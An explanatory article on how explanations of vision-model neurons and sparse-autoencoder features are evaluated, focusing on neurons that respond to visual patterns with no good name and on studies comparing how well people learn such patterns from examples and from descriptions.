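# Evaluating explanations of vision-model neurons that respond to patterns without names

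## What is a neuron explanation, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

A vision network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns an image's pixels into an output, such as an object's name or a caption. Some of these numbers track something recognisable. For example, one is high when a photograph contains a dog's head and low otherwise, and another is high wherever an edge curves at a particular angle. A neuron explanation describes, in a form people can use, which images make one of the intermediate numbers high. Most explanations are short phrases ("dog heads"), but an explanation can also be a set of example images or a formula.

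Evaluating an explanation means finding out how well it fits the neuron. This seems easy for "dog heads", but it is less obvious how to do it for a neuron that responds to one particular weave of fine lines on any object. People have no ready word for this weave, and short phrases such as "stripes" or "mesh" also describe many images that don't activate the neuron. The weave is a non-verbal pattern, meaning that a neuron detects it but a short phrase does not identify it accurately.

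### From pixels to activations

A convolutional network slides filters, small blocks of weights covering perhaps five by five positions, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, a function called ReLU replaces it with zero. The result is a map with one number for each position, large where the image resembles the filter. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how this builds a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights that connect it to an earlier, cruder curve detector are strongly positive along an arc, so it activates when the cruder detector activates at successive points of a curve.

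A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so "neuron" usually means the filter's whole map, called a channel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which they trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels. To get a single number from a channel for an image, one can take the highest or average value on its map.

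Vision transformers, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cut an image into square patches and feed the sequence of patches to a transformer, the kind of network that was already standard for text. Each patch becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, attention brings information from other patches into each vector. Then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to its original length. The entries of the longer list are the transformer's neurons, and each neuron has one activation per patch. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*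 that the image encoder of Gemma 3, a model that handles both pictures and text, produces 4,096 vectors for one image. They average over all positions to get one number.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the more general term "unit" for any part of a network whose activity is a single number computed from the input. Units include neurons, channels and weighted combinations of neurons, which are also called directions. In practice, researchers often call all of these "neurons", which is fine except where the difference matters.

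One reason to label units is that a label can reveal something the network learned without being taught. Bau and colleagues found that channel 150 in VGG-16 responds to airplanes, although the training data had labels only for related scenes such as airfields and hangars, and none for airplanes. A simple threshold on this one channel separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Oikarinen and colleagues give a practical reason, which is that people who understand the parts of a model may be better able to make it safe and reliable.

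### Neurons with several meanings, and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons, unlike channel 150, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues give the classic example, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these images had some subtle property in common, they generated pictures that activate the neuron strongly. The pictures showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes? (2025)* reports a polysemantic neuron in a vision transformer that activates on circles, squares, pink and red. A popular account of the cause is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis, at least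 for large language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic in other ways, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the meanings apart. An SAE is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activity of one layer. Writing h for the layer's activation vector at one patch, the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use computes

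z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), and then ĥ = Dz + b,

where E and D are matrices of weights and b and c are lists of constants. The list z is much longer than h. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h and at the same time penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries of z are above zero for any one patch. Each entry is an SAE feature, and the hope is that each has one meaning. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP, a vision model that learned from images and their captions, and found features for visual patterns as well as for objects. SAEs can be larger still. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out that with more than 100,000 features, labelling by hand is out of the question, which is one reason why researchers now let other models write the explanations.

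The hope seems better justified for language than for images. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, randomly chosen SAE features were clearly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) scores features by how consistently each one has a single meaning. At one layer of a model that handles both text and images, the score was 0.869 for language and 0.492 for vision. An SAE feature in a vision model may therefore still mix several meanings, so its explanation needs testing as much as a neuron's does.

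### What an explanation approximates

Oikarinen and colleagues define an explanation in terms of the function f that takes an image x to the neuron's activation f(x). The network computes f exactly, but with millions of multiplications that no person can follow. An explanation is an approximation of f that a person can apply. The explanation "dog heads" therefore predicts that images with dog heads will activate the neuron and that images without them will not. One of these predictions can be right while the other is badly wrong.

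This is an input-based explanation. An output-based explanation approximates a different function, from the neuron's activation to the network's output, which researchers can study by changing the activation. Bau and colleagues set four of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero and tested how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Balanced accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The four channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. An input-based explanation such as "responds to snow" does not imply an output-based one such as "the network uses it to recognise ski resorts", or vice versa. For example, a channel could respond to snow every time even if later layers don't use it.

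The distinction between input-based and output-based explanations is less clear when producing them. Ferrando and colleagues show Gemma 3 a blank white image, add the direction of one SAE feature to the activity of its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. The resulting phrase comes from the feature's effect on the output, but it can still be tested as an input-based explanation, by generating images that fit the phrase and measuring whether the feature responds to them. These phrases did worse than phrases written from the feature's most activating images, and a method that combined the two sources did best. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) also found that combining them helps in language models. So the source of an explanation does not determine what it is good for, and how well it predicts which images activate a neuron is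 a question about f alone, however the explanation was produced.

### Six images and one neuron

Testing an approximation of f takes a set of images on which to compare the two. This is the probing dataset. Running the network on each of its n images and writing down the neuron's activation gives the activation vector,

a = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)).

The concept vector is a list of the same length that records the degree to which the explanation applies to each image. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both vectors with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets and a probing dataset of six animal pictures. The table shows the neuron's activation vector, simplified to 1 for active and 0 for inactive, next to the concept vectors of three candidate explanations.

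| Image | Neuron's activation | "dog" | "pet" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monkey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Pet" agrees with the neuron on every image. "Dog" is too narrow and misses the cat. "Animal" is too broad. It covers all three active images but also predicts activity for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, an error that can't be found by looking only at the images that activate the neuron. A metric turns such a pair of columns into one number, and metrics differ a good deal in how much weight they give to the missed cat and to the three false predictions.

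Real activations come in degrees, so a yes-or-no column requires a threshold. Bau and colleagues count a channel as active wherever its activation is in the top 1% of that channel's values. The entries can stand for whole images, patches or single pixels. Patches and pixels let us check whether the neuron responds to the dog or to the lawn behind it.

The choice of probing dataset also matters. "Cats and dogs" would fill in the same column as "pet", so no metric could separate the two on these six images. Adding a picture of a hamster would let a metric tell them apart. In a real case, Stevens and colleagues had found a CLIP feature that responds to Brazilian landmarks, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and they searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. One feature did activate on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs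 that activated it most showed lamps. A related precaution is to evaluate an explanation on images that were not used to write it, because it may fit only the images its writer saw.

The activation vector comes from the network, and whoever or whatever fills in the concept vector is the concept source. Human raters can judge each image, and each entry may then be the share of raters who agree that the explanation applies. An existing dataset may already have the labels. A model can also supply them. Bau and colleagues used one that marks the pixels belonging to each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. Or an image generator can produce new pictures from the explanation, with the prompt serving as the label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does this, then measures how consistently the neuron activates on the new pictures. But Oikarinen and colleagues warn that prompts make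 incomplete labels. If generated pictures of dogs are labelled 1 and a set of ordinary photographs is labelled 0, any photograph that contains a dog has the wrong label.

### With or without a correct answer

Each explanation's score in the table depends only on how well its concept vector fits the neuron's activation vector. This method, called direct matching, does not require knowing that "pet" was the right answer.

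The alternative is to compare an explanation with a reference description, a phrase treated as the right answer. MILAN, a 2022 system that writes descriptions of neurons, was evaluated this way. Crowdworkers described the images that activate a neuron most, and MILAN's description was scored by how close it came to theirs. Closeness usually means distance in a text embedding, a numerical encoding in which phrases with similar meanings lie near each other.

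This is reasonable for neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is a correct description by design. Neurons in the middle of a network have no such name, so the comparison works only if a correct phrase exists and someone can find it. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that such a phrase exists for many real neurons, citing polysemanticity and "non-verbal concepts like specific graphical patterns". For these neurons, they recommend measuring how well the explanation matches the neuron.

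The remark is brief, and they do not follow it up with an experiment on such neurons. But it fits Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that may or may not have a natural description in human terms. They also note that most research has dealt with concepts people readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

Direct matching can in principle work without words, because it only needs some way to fill in an explanation's concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel in which the explanation was a group of images that strongly activate a neuron. Participants judged whether a new image resembled the group. Their answers form a concept vector just as judgements about "pet" would, without anyone having to name the pattern.

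## Which visual patterns do neurons detect that are hard to put into words?

Nobody has listed all the patterns that vision neurons detect. The closest thing to a survey is the work that tries to name every neuron in a network, because neurons that get a poor name, or none, may detect patterns that are hard to put into words.

### Naming neurons from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an automatic way to match neurons with named visual concepts. It uses Broden, a collection of labelled images they assembled from five existing datasets. The labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, and each corresponds to an English word. Most labels mark individual pixels, though texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is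 labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method takes one neuron at a time:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions of each label in turn. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.
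5. Give the neuron the label with the highest score, and count the neuron as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The summary for a layer is the number of different labels with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

A threshold of 0.04 is low because the overlap only has to exceed 4% of the two regions' combined area. A neuron can therefore get a label even if most of its active region lies outside the labelled area. Typical scores are not much higher. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports an average IoU of 0.059 for the best single label per neuron in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier.

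The Network Dissection team checked its labels against human judgement using AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which the team had trained to recognise scenes. Three people had written short phrases for each neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters had decided whether the resulting phrase was valid. Neurons with a valid phrase count as interpretable. Raters then voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied it. The table gives the results for textures and colours from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study. The last two columns show the average share of "yes" votes for texture neurons.

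| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrase fits texture neuron | Network Dissection label fits texture neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 68% | 26% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 81% | 58% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 42% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 81% | 54% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 96% | 39% |

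Colours and textures account for nearly all the interpretable neurons in conv1 and for 98 of the 126 in conv2. Object neurons dominate the later layers, but the number of texture neurons keeps rising until conv4, and conv5 still has 23. Broden's labels describe these neurons poorly. In conv5, texture labels won 39% of the votes cast on them, while object labels won 75%.

People's own phrases did much better, but this is only weak evidence that the right words exist and Broden just lacks them. Raters saw only patches that activate the neuron strongly, so a phrase could win their votes by being vague. For one neuron that Network Dissection labelled "perforated", the human phrase was "pattern".

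### What happens to a neuron that no label fits

If no label scores above 0.04, the neuron isn't counted. Bau and colleagues warn that this can happen even when a neuron detects something understandable, if Broden has no label for it. A low score could therefore mean either that the neuron has no clear pattern or that its pattern is missing from the list.

A neuron may also get a label that fits badly but still meets the threshold for being assigned. The 2017 study by Bau and colleagues shows several AlexNet neurons whose automatic labels differ from the phrases people wrote: "chequered" for "windows", "lined" for "grid pattern", "banded" for "corrugated", and "crosswalk" for "horizontal lines". In the last case, the label names one object that has the pattern people described.

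Mu and Andreas tried to express more with the same labels by joining them with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's explanation was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. With formulas of up to ten labels, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. They then inspected 128 neurons by hand. For 28 of them, the images shared a visible property although the words in the formula were unrelated, as with the rails. Another 40 responded to at least some things that really were unrelated.

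The words in a formula can therefore look like a jumble even when the pattern is coherent. But "vertical rails" is an ordinary English phrase, so this neuron shows a gap in the dataset more than a gap in the language. Neurons that researchers studied without a list of labels are more helpful for finding gaps in the language.

### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers studying the early layers of InceptionV1 found fifteen neurons they had not expected to exist, in a layer called mixed3a. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), each activates where an image has fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth, slowly changing brightness (low spatial frequency) on the other.

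These neurons activate where the amount of detail in an image changes, even if no object ends there. Photographs that activate them often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a laptop. They also activate on the text of a watermark and on the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. Describing them as object boundary detectors would therefore be wrong, although it would be a reasonable guess from the most typical images.

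Three further kinds of evidence support the researchers' description. First, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to make a neuron activate more. The resulting images had fine detail on one side and little on the other, even when the procedure also rewarded variety. Second, they drew artificial patterns with two regions of different frequency, and varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. Third, they examined the weights and found that two groups of neurons in the layer below supply most of the input. One group responds to high frequencies in general and the other to low frequencies, and each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement.

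The description still leaves out colour. In the generated images, the detailed side was always green and magenta, possibly because some of the high-frequency neurons in earlier layers respond slightly to those colours. Measurements are needed to tell whether this matters for ordinary photographs.

The researchers also found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

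### Lattices, cables and diagonal lines

More recent examples come from FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by starting with noise and removing it over several steps. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied the model with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

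In an early layer, they found features for graphical patterns that turn up on very different objects:

- One responds to regular grids and lattices.
- One responds to thin cables and wires hanging in the air.
- One responds to diagonal lines, whether they belong to the edge of a smartphone, a power line or a ski pole.
- One responds to the seam between a blue or green region and a red one, whatever the objects are. The active patches lie along the seam and not inside either region.

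The phrases rest on little evidence. Mazur and colleagues selected 256 of each transcoder's 49,152 features for display, favouring features that had sharp peaks of activation and were not too rare. They interpreted each one from the images for the five prompts that activated it most. "Diagonal lines" may therefore describe those images correctly but still be too broad, since the feature may, for instance, respond only to lines of a particular thickness or slope, or only to lines on a plain background. Because of the selection, the examples also don't show how common such features are.

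Some features in later layers are just as hard to name. In the last of the three layers that Mazur and colleagues show, one feature is active along the right-hand outline of the central object, next to the object rather than on it. The kind of object doesn't seem to matter.

### Texture and colour in late layers

Vision networks are usually described as detecting edges, colours and textures in early layers and objects in late layers. If this were true of every network, patterns that are hard to put into words would mostly be a problem in early layers. Mahaut and Baroni (2026) tested this description on four large models in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. ViT and ConvNeXt learned to classify images, while iGPT and DINOv2 learned without class labels. iGPT predicts the next pixel, and DINOv2 learns partly by matching its own outputs and partly from another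 model.

Mahaut and Baroni measured three low-level properties of 2,000 photographs: the share of pixels that lie on an edge, the balance of red and blue, and how much the brightness varies from pixel to pixel. For each property, they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine groups. At several depths in each model, they then found the ten images with the most similar activations to each image and measured what share of them were in a group with it. If the images were arranged at random, that share would be 15.2%.

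This figure was above 48% in the early layers of all four models. In the late layers, it fell considerably in ViT and ConvNeXt, as the usual account predicts, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. For example, the late-layer neighbours of a photograph of a dog on a lawn in DINOv2 are also dogs, mostly with green grass of a similar texture behind them, while its neighbours in ConvNeXt include dogs on logs and wooden floors.

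This evidence is about whole layers, so low-level information could survive in DINOv2's late layers without any single neuron responding to a texture. But Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to examine single neurons in versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example by adding colour to grey photographs. They found many texture detectors and few object detectors in the last convolutional layer. Together, these results suggest that a model's training task matters as much as depth. A model that has to predict pixels must keep the texture of the grass around a dog, which a classifier can discard once it has recognised the dog.

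### Forty-seven words for texture

Broden's texture labels come from the Describable Textures Dataset, and how those labels were chosen shows why textures are hard to label. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) started with 98 English words from earlier psychological research. They dropped "corrugated" because it concerns the shape of a surface more than its appearance, and "messy" because it may not correspond to any visual feature. They also merged similar words, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed". This left 47 words, including "banded", "cobwebbed", "freckled", "knitted" and "zigzagged". They collected 120 typical images for each word.

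Shortening the list of texture words makes sense for describing textures to other people, since many of the original words overlap. But a neuron may well distinguish a flat spiral from a corkscrew. When people described one of AlexNet's neurons as "corrugated", Network Dissection could not have given it that label, because the word was no longer on the list.

A longer list would help only up to a point, because textures vary continuously. Even the simplest striped pattern, in which brightness rises and falls smoothly, has several properties that can take any value in a range. Its brightness at position (x, y) is

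I(x, y) = m + c · cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/λ + φ),

where m is the average brightness, θ the orientation, λ the spacing of the stripes, c the contrast and φ the phase, which says how far the stripes are shifted sideways. Changing any of these a little gives a slightly different pattern, and "striped" applies to nearly all of them.

A neuron can be much more selective than the word "striped" suggests. Suppose a neuron responds only to stripes in a twelfth of all orientations and a fifth of the spacings that occur in photographs. If the dataset's 120 typical striped images were spread evenly over both properties, the neuron would activate on about two of them. "Striped" would correctly describe everything that activates the neuron, but it would be a poor predictor of which images do.

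Whether an explanation has to mention phase, meaning where the light and dark stripes fall, depends on whether it is about one position or the whole image. If a filter's weights match a set of stripes at one position, shifting the stripes by half their spacing puts light where dark was. The weighted sum there becomes negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. But the highest value on the channel's map hardly changes, because the same filter now matches at a neighbouring position.

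People can use more than one word to describe a pattern. For *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), five people described each image in the dataset in at least five words. Removing rare expressions left 655 phrases, most no longer than three words. Phrases can be combined to make a description more specific. "Thin diagonal black lines" covers far fewer patterns than "striped", but it doesn't give the lines' exact width or angle, which would require numbers.

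### Four kinds of non-verbal pattern

The cases so far are hard to put into words for different reasons, and each reason causes a different problem when evaluating explanations.

**No word exists.** High-low frequency detectors are the clearest example. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area "bokeh", but there is no everyday word for the place where fine detail gives way to smoothness, so the researchers had to coin a name. The idea can be explained in one sentence, but a correct explanation may still score badly if it is compared with a reference description. People who see the microphone and the hummingbird for the first time would probably write "blurry background" or "edge of an object", and the better explanation would look worse against that reference.

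**A word exists but is too broad.** A neuron may respond to only one kind of stripes but get the label "striped" or "banded". Like "animal" for the imaginary pet neuron, this label is wrong only on images that don't activate the neuron, so the probing dataset needs to include other kinds of stripes. Someone also has to decide which images are striped. Cimpoi and colleagues call their texture attributes subjective and collected five judgements for each annotation, so some of an explanation's apparent errors may be errors in the image labels.

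**Some patterns can be described only at length or with a set of measurements.** "Fine detail on one side, smooth on the other" describes all fifteen high-low frequency detectors equally well. To tell one from the other fourteen, an explanation must add at least the angle of the dividing line. Curve detectors also need this kind of detail, because they differ in the orientation of the curve they respond to. An explanation can be accurate, but a rater may not be able to apply it. Few people can judge by eye whether a border in a photograph is at 40 or 60 degrees, or how much finer the detail is on one side. A low score could then mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the person or model applying it could not follow it. It is also unclear in advance how much each additional detail improves the predictions.

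**Viewers see no common pattern.** Across AlexNet's five convolutional layers, raters accepted no phrase for 494 of 1,376 neurons, or 36%. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), which supplied the phrases, reports a similar result, with around 60% of the neurons in each layer reaching its threshold of 75% precision. Both figures depend on the same phrases, so they aren't independent evidence.

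Some of the remaining neurons may respond to a single pattern rather than a mixture of unrelated things. In AlexNet's first layer, each neuron multiplies the pixels directly by one fixed block of weights, so it has a single template and cannot combine, say, a cat detector with a car detector. Yet raters accepted no phrase for 39 of the 96 neurons in that layer. The people who wrote the phrases may have missed a pattern, or seen one and described it badly. In deeper layers, neurons can also respond to real mixtures, and the images that activate a neuron most may look equally incoherent whether it detects a mixture or a single nameless pattern. An evaluation that relies on viewers' first impressions will therefore confuse nameless patterns with mixtures.

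## Can people recognise a pattern that they cannot describe?

People may see what a neuron's images have in common even if nobody finds a good phrase for it, and the images themselves might then work as an explanation. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how well people recognise a pattern and how well they describe it, using the same groups of images.

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut photographs of one kind of object into segments and grouped the segments that produced similar activity in an image classifier. Thirty people then looked at six segments at a time, five from one group and one from elsewhere, and picked the odd one out 99% of the time. Participants agreed much less when asked for a one-word description. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

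Agreement on a word is a poor measure of whether people can describe a pattern, so the difference between 99% and 56% means less than it seems to. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", but someone could probably use any of these words to find more images of the same sort.

A psychology experiment comes closer to recognition without words. For *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) made black-and-white textures by scattering tiny squares of pixels at random over an image. Two families of textures differed in which squares they contained, so the difference was spread over the whole image rather than confined to one spot. Participants sorted 400 textures into the two families and learned after each one whether they were right. Of 42 people, 28 reached 80% correct and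 stayed there until the end. In a second experiment, successful learners rated textures from different families 1.8 points more different after training than before, on a nine-point scale.

So people can learn a texture that was designed to be hard to describe. But the 80% criterion measures only whether people sorted correctly, and some learners may have found words for what they saw. Comparing descriptions with examples directly requires a test that uses both for the same task.

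### One task, with examples or with words

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, designed such a test. It works for any group C of images that a yes-or-no rule picks out, such as all the images that push a neuron's activation above a threshold. A participant sees a set R of ten images from C and two new images, u and v. One of the new images belongs to C and the other doesn't, and the participant has to say which one belongs. If z stands for the position of the correct image and h for the participant's answer, the learnability of the group is

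L(C) = Pr[h(R, u, v) = z],

which is the share of correct answers over many such tasks. Guessing gives 50%. For describability, a short description d takes the place of the ten examples and everything else stays the same:

D(C, d) = Pr[h(d, u, v) = z].

A description succeeds if people who read it choose the right image, so participants never have to name anything or judge whether a phrase is good. But D depends on the particular description as well as on the group, so a low value can mean only that the description was bad. High learnability with low describability points to a non-verbal pattern only if nobody could easily write a better description.

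Laina and colleagues applied the test to clusters of ImageNet photographs, not to single neurons. The clusters came from two networks that had learned without labels. SeLa sorts images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. MoCo turns each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers grouped these lists into 3,000 clusters with a standard algorithm. They tested 70 clusters from each network, with 20 tasks per cluster and three answers per task. Overall, 25,829 people answered about 12,000 different tasks, including some on ordinary ImageNet classes. In the description tasks, each person could answer only one task per cluster per day, which kept people from learning the cluster from the pictures they were choosing between.

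To see whether the results depend on how well a cluster matches a familiar category, they also calculated each cluster's purity,

Π(C) = 1 − H(C)/log K,

where K is the number of ImageNet labels (1,000) and H(C) is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, a measure of how mixed they are. A purity of 1 means that all images have the same label. A purity of 0.5 means that the cluster is as mixed as one spread evenly over about 32 labels, and at 0.35 the equivalent is about 90 labels.

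The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten clusters in each range of purity. People wrote the descriptions by hand. In the columns headed "examples" and "description", the wrong image came from another cluster chosen at random. In the columns headed "similar cluster", participants again saw examples, but the wrong image came from the most similar cluster.

| Purity | SeLa: examples | SeLa: description | SeLa: similar cluster | MoCo: examples | MoCo: description | MoCo: similar cluster |
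|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 74.8 |

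### Where examples and descriptions come apart

Above a purity of 0.4, descriptions work almost as well as examples, which have an advantage of at most 2.9 percentage points. The advantage was larger for 20 ordinary ImageNet classes, where people scored 99.0% with examples and 95.6% with the class name. These classes have names by definition, so a gap of two or three points is not evidence of a nameless pattern. Some of the gap may come from ambiguous words, since the 20 class names included "admiral" and "monarch", which are butterflies in ImageNet.

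High scores in the middle of the table also show that a group can be easy to learn without matching any ImageNet label. One SeLa cluster consists of pictures of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most frequent label in the cluster is "bassinet".

In the lowest range of purity, the results for MoCo and SeLa clusters go in opposite directions. For MoCo clusters, examples did better than descriptions (89.8% to 78.3%), as one would expect if some patterns are easier to see than to describe. For SeLa clusters, descriptions did better than examples (84.2% to 71.8%).

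A description can work better than examples because people then know what to look at. Many of the clusters with low purity consist of blurry or grainy photographs of unrelated subjects. People who see ten of them will probably look for a common subject and find none, but they would know to ignore the subject if they read "low quality photo". Participants who saw examples of these SeLa clusters also agreed with each other less than those who read descriptions (0.33 compared with 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). A group that people struggle to learn from ten examples may therefore still have a pattern. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues gave people 400 textures with feedback, and their participants would probably have learned much less from ten.

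The MoCo result is the study's best evidence for patterns that people recognise more easily than they describe, but the wording of the descriptions may explain part of the gap. Laina and colleagues also produced descriptions automatically. A captioning model described every image in a cluster, and a program chose the caption closest in meaning to the cluster's other captions and furthest from those of other clusters. On the same MoCo clusters, these descriptions scored 83.7%, closing almost half of the gap left by the human-written ones. Further improvements in wording might close more of it.

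It is also unclear how many clusters the gap comes from. An average difference of 11.5 points across ten clusters adds up to 115 points. Three clusters could account for all of it if people scored 90% on them with examples and had to guess with descriptions, but so could a moderate difference in all ten. Laina and colleagues' confidence intervals for the two MoCo scores don't overlap, but they were calculated as if 600 answers about only ten clusters were independent. Another ten clusters might give a noticeably different result.

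### The choice of wrong image

Most of these scores are high partly because the task is easy. A random photograph usually looks nothing like the cluster, so even a vague description is enough to rule it out.

The imaginary neuron responds only to stripes of a certain orientation and spacing. If one photograph in fifty contains stripes, someone who reads the description "striped" will choose correctly when the wrong image has no stripes and guess when it does. Their expected score is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 99%. If the wrong image always had stripes of another orientation, the expected score with the same description would be 50%.

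Two reviewers raised related objections in the study's peer reviews, which were published by the conference that accepted it, NeurIPS (2020). One suspected that random wrong images made the task much easier. The other pointed out that a bad description could succeed through a single loosely related word. For example, if a caption mentions the wrong food, people will still prefer a picture of food to a picture of a car.

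Another test by Laina and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They entered the automatic descriptions of SeLa's clusters into an image search engine, collected ten pictures for each, and had SeLa assign the pictures to clusters. SeLa ranked a picture found with the right description above one found with another cluster's description 91% of the time. But it placed only 8% of the pictures in the correct one of its 3,000 clusters. For the clusters in the human study, using descriptions written by people raised the share of pictures placed correctly from 13% to 18%.

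The "similar cluster" columns make the task harder. To find the most similar cluster, Laina and colleagues averaged the network's representation f(x) over the images in each cluster,

α(C) = (1/|C|) Σ f(x),

and chose the cluster C′ for which the distance |α(C) − α(C′)| was smallest. Scores then fell to between 55% and 75%, even for clusters in which nearly every image has the same label.

Much of this drop comes from the number of clusters. With 3,000 clusters for photographs from 1,000 classes, the most similar cluster often shows the same thing. Some divisions are easy to see. SeLa separates snow leopard portraits from photographs of the whole animal, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. Other divisions seem arbitrary, and nobody could learn them from examples. Laina and colleagues therefore advise against judging a cluster's coherence by this score alone.

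The same caution applies to neurons, because two images just above and just below an activation threshold may look alike. A participant who can't tell them apart may still recognise the pattern. A fairer wrong image for the stripe neuron would have clear stripes but barely activate it.

Laina and colleagues report describability results only for tests in which the wrong images were chosen at random. Their study therefore can't show whether descriptions work even less well than examples when the wrong images resemble the right one, where a word such as "striped" should help least.

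### Felt and black circles

Laina and colleagues suggest names for two SeLa clusters that at first seem hard to describe: "felt material" for one whose images share a material, and "black circle" for one whose images share a shape. Their automatic method labelled these clusters "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee", after the most prominent objects in the pictures.

But these are ordinary phrases, like "vertical rails". A captioning model had difficulty describing the clusters because it had learned from captions about objects, which rarely mention textures and patterns. When a model writes the explanations, as is now common, a bad explanation may result from the model's training rather than a limit of language.

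### Clicking on a feature and describing it

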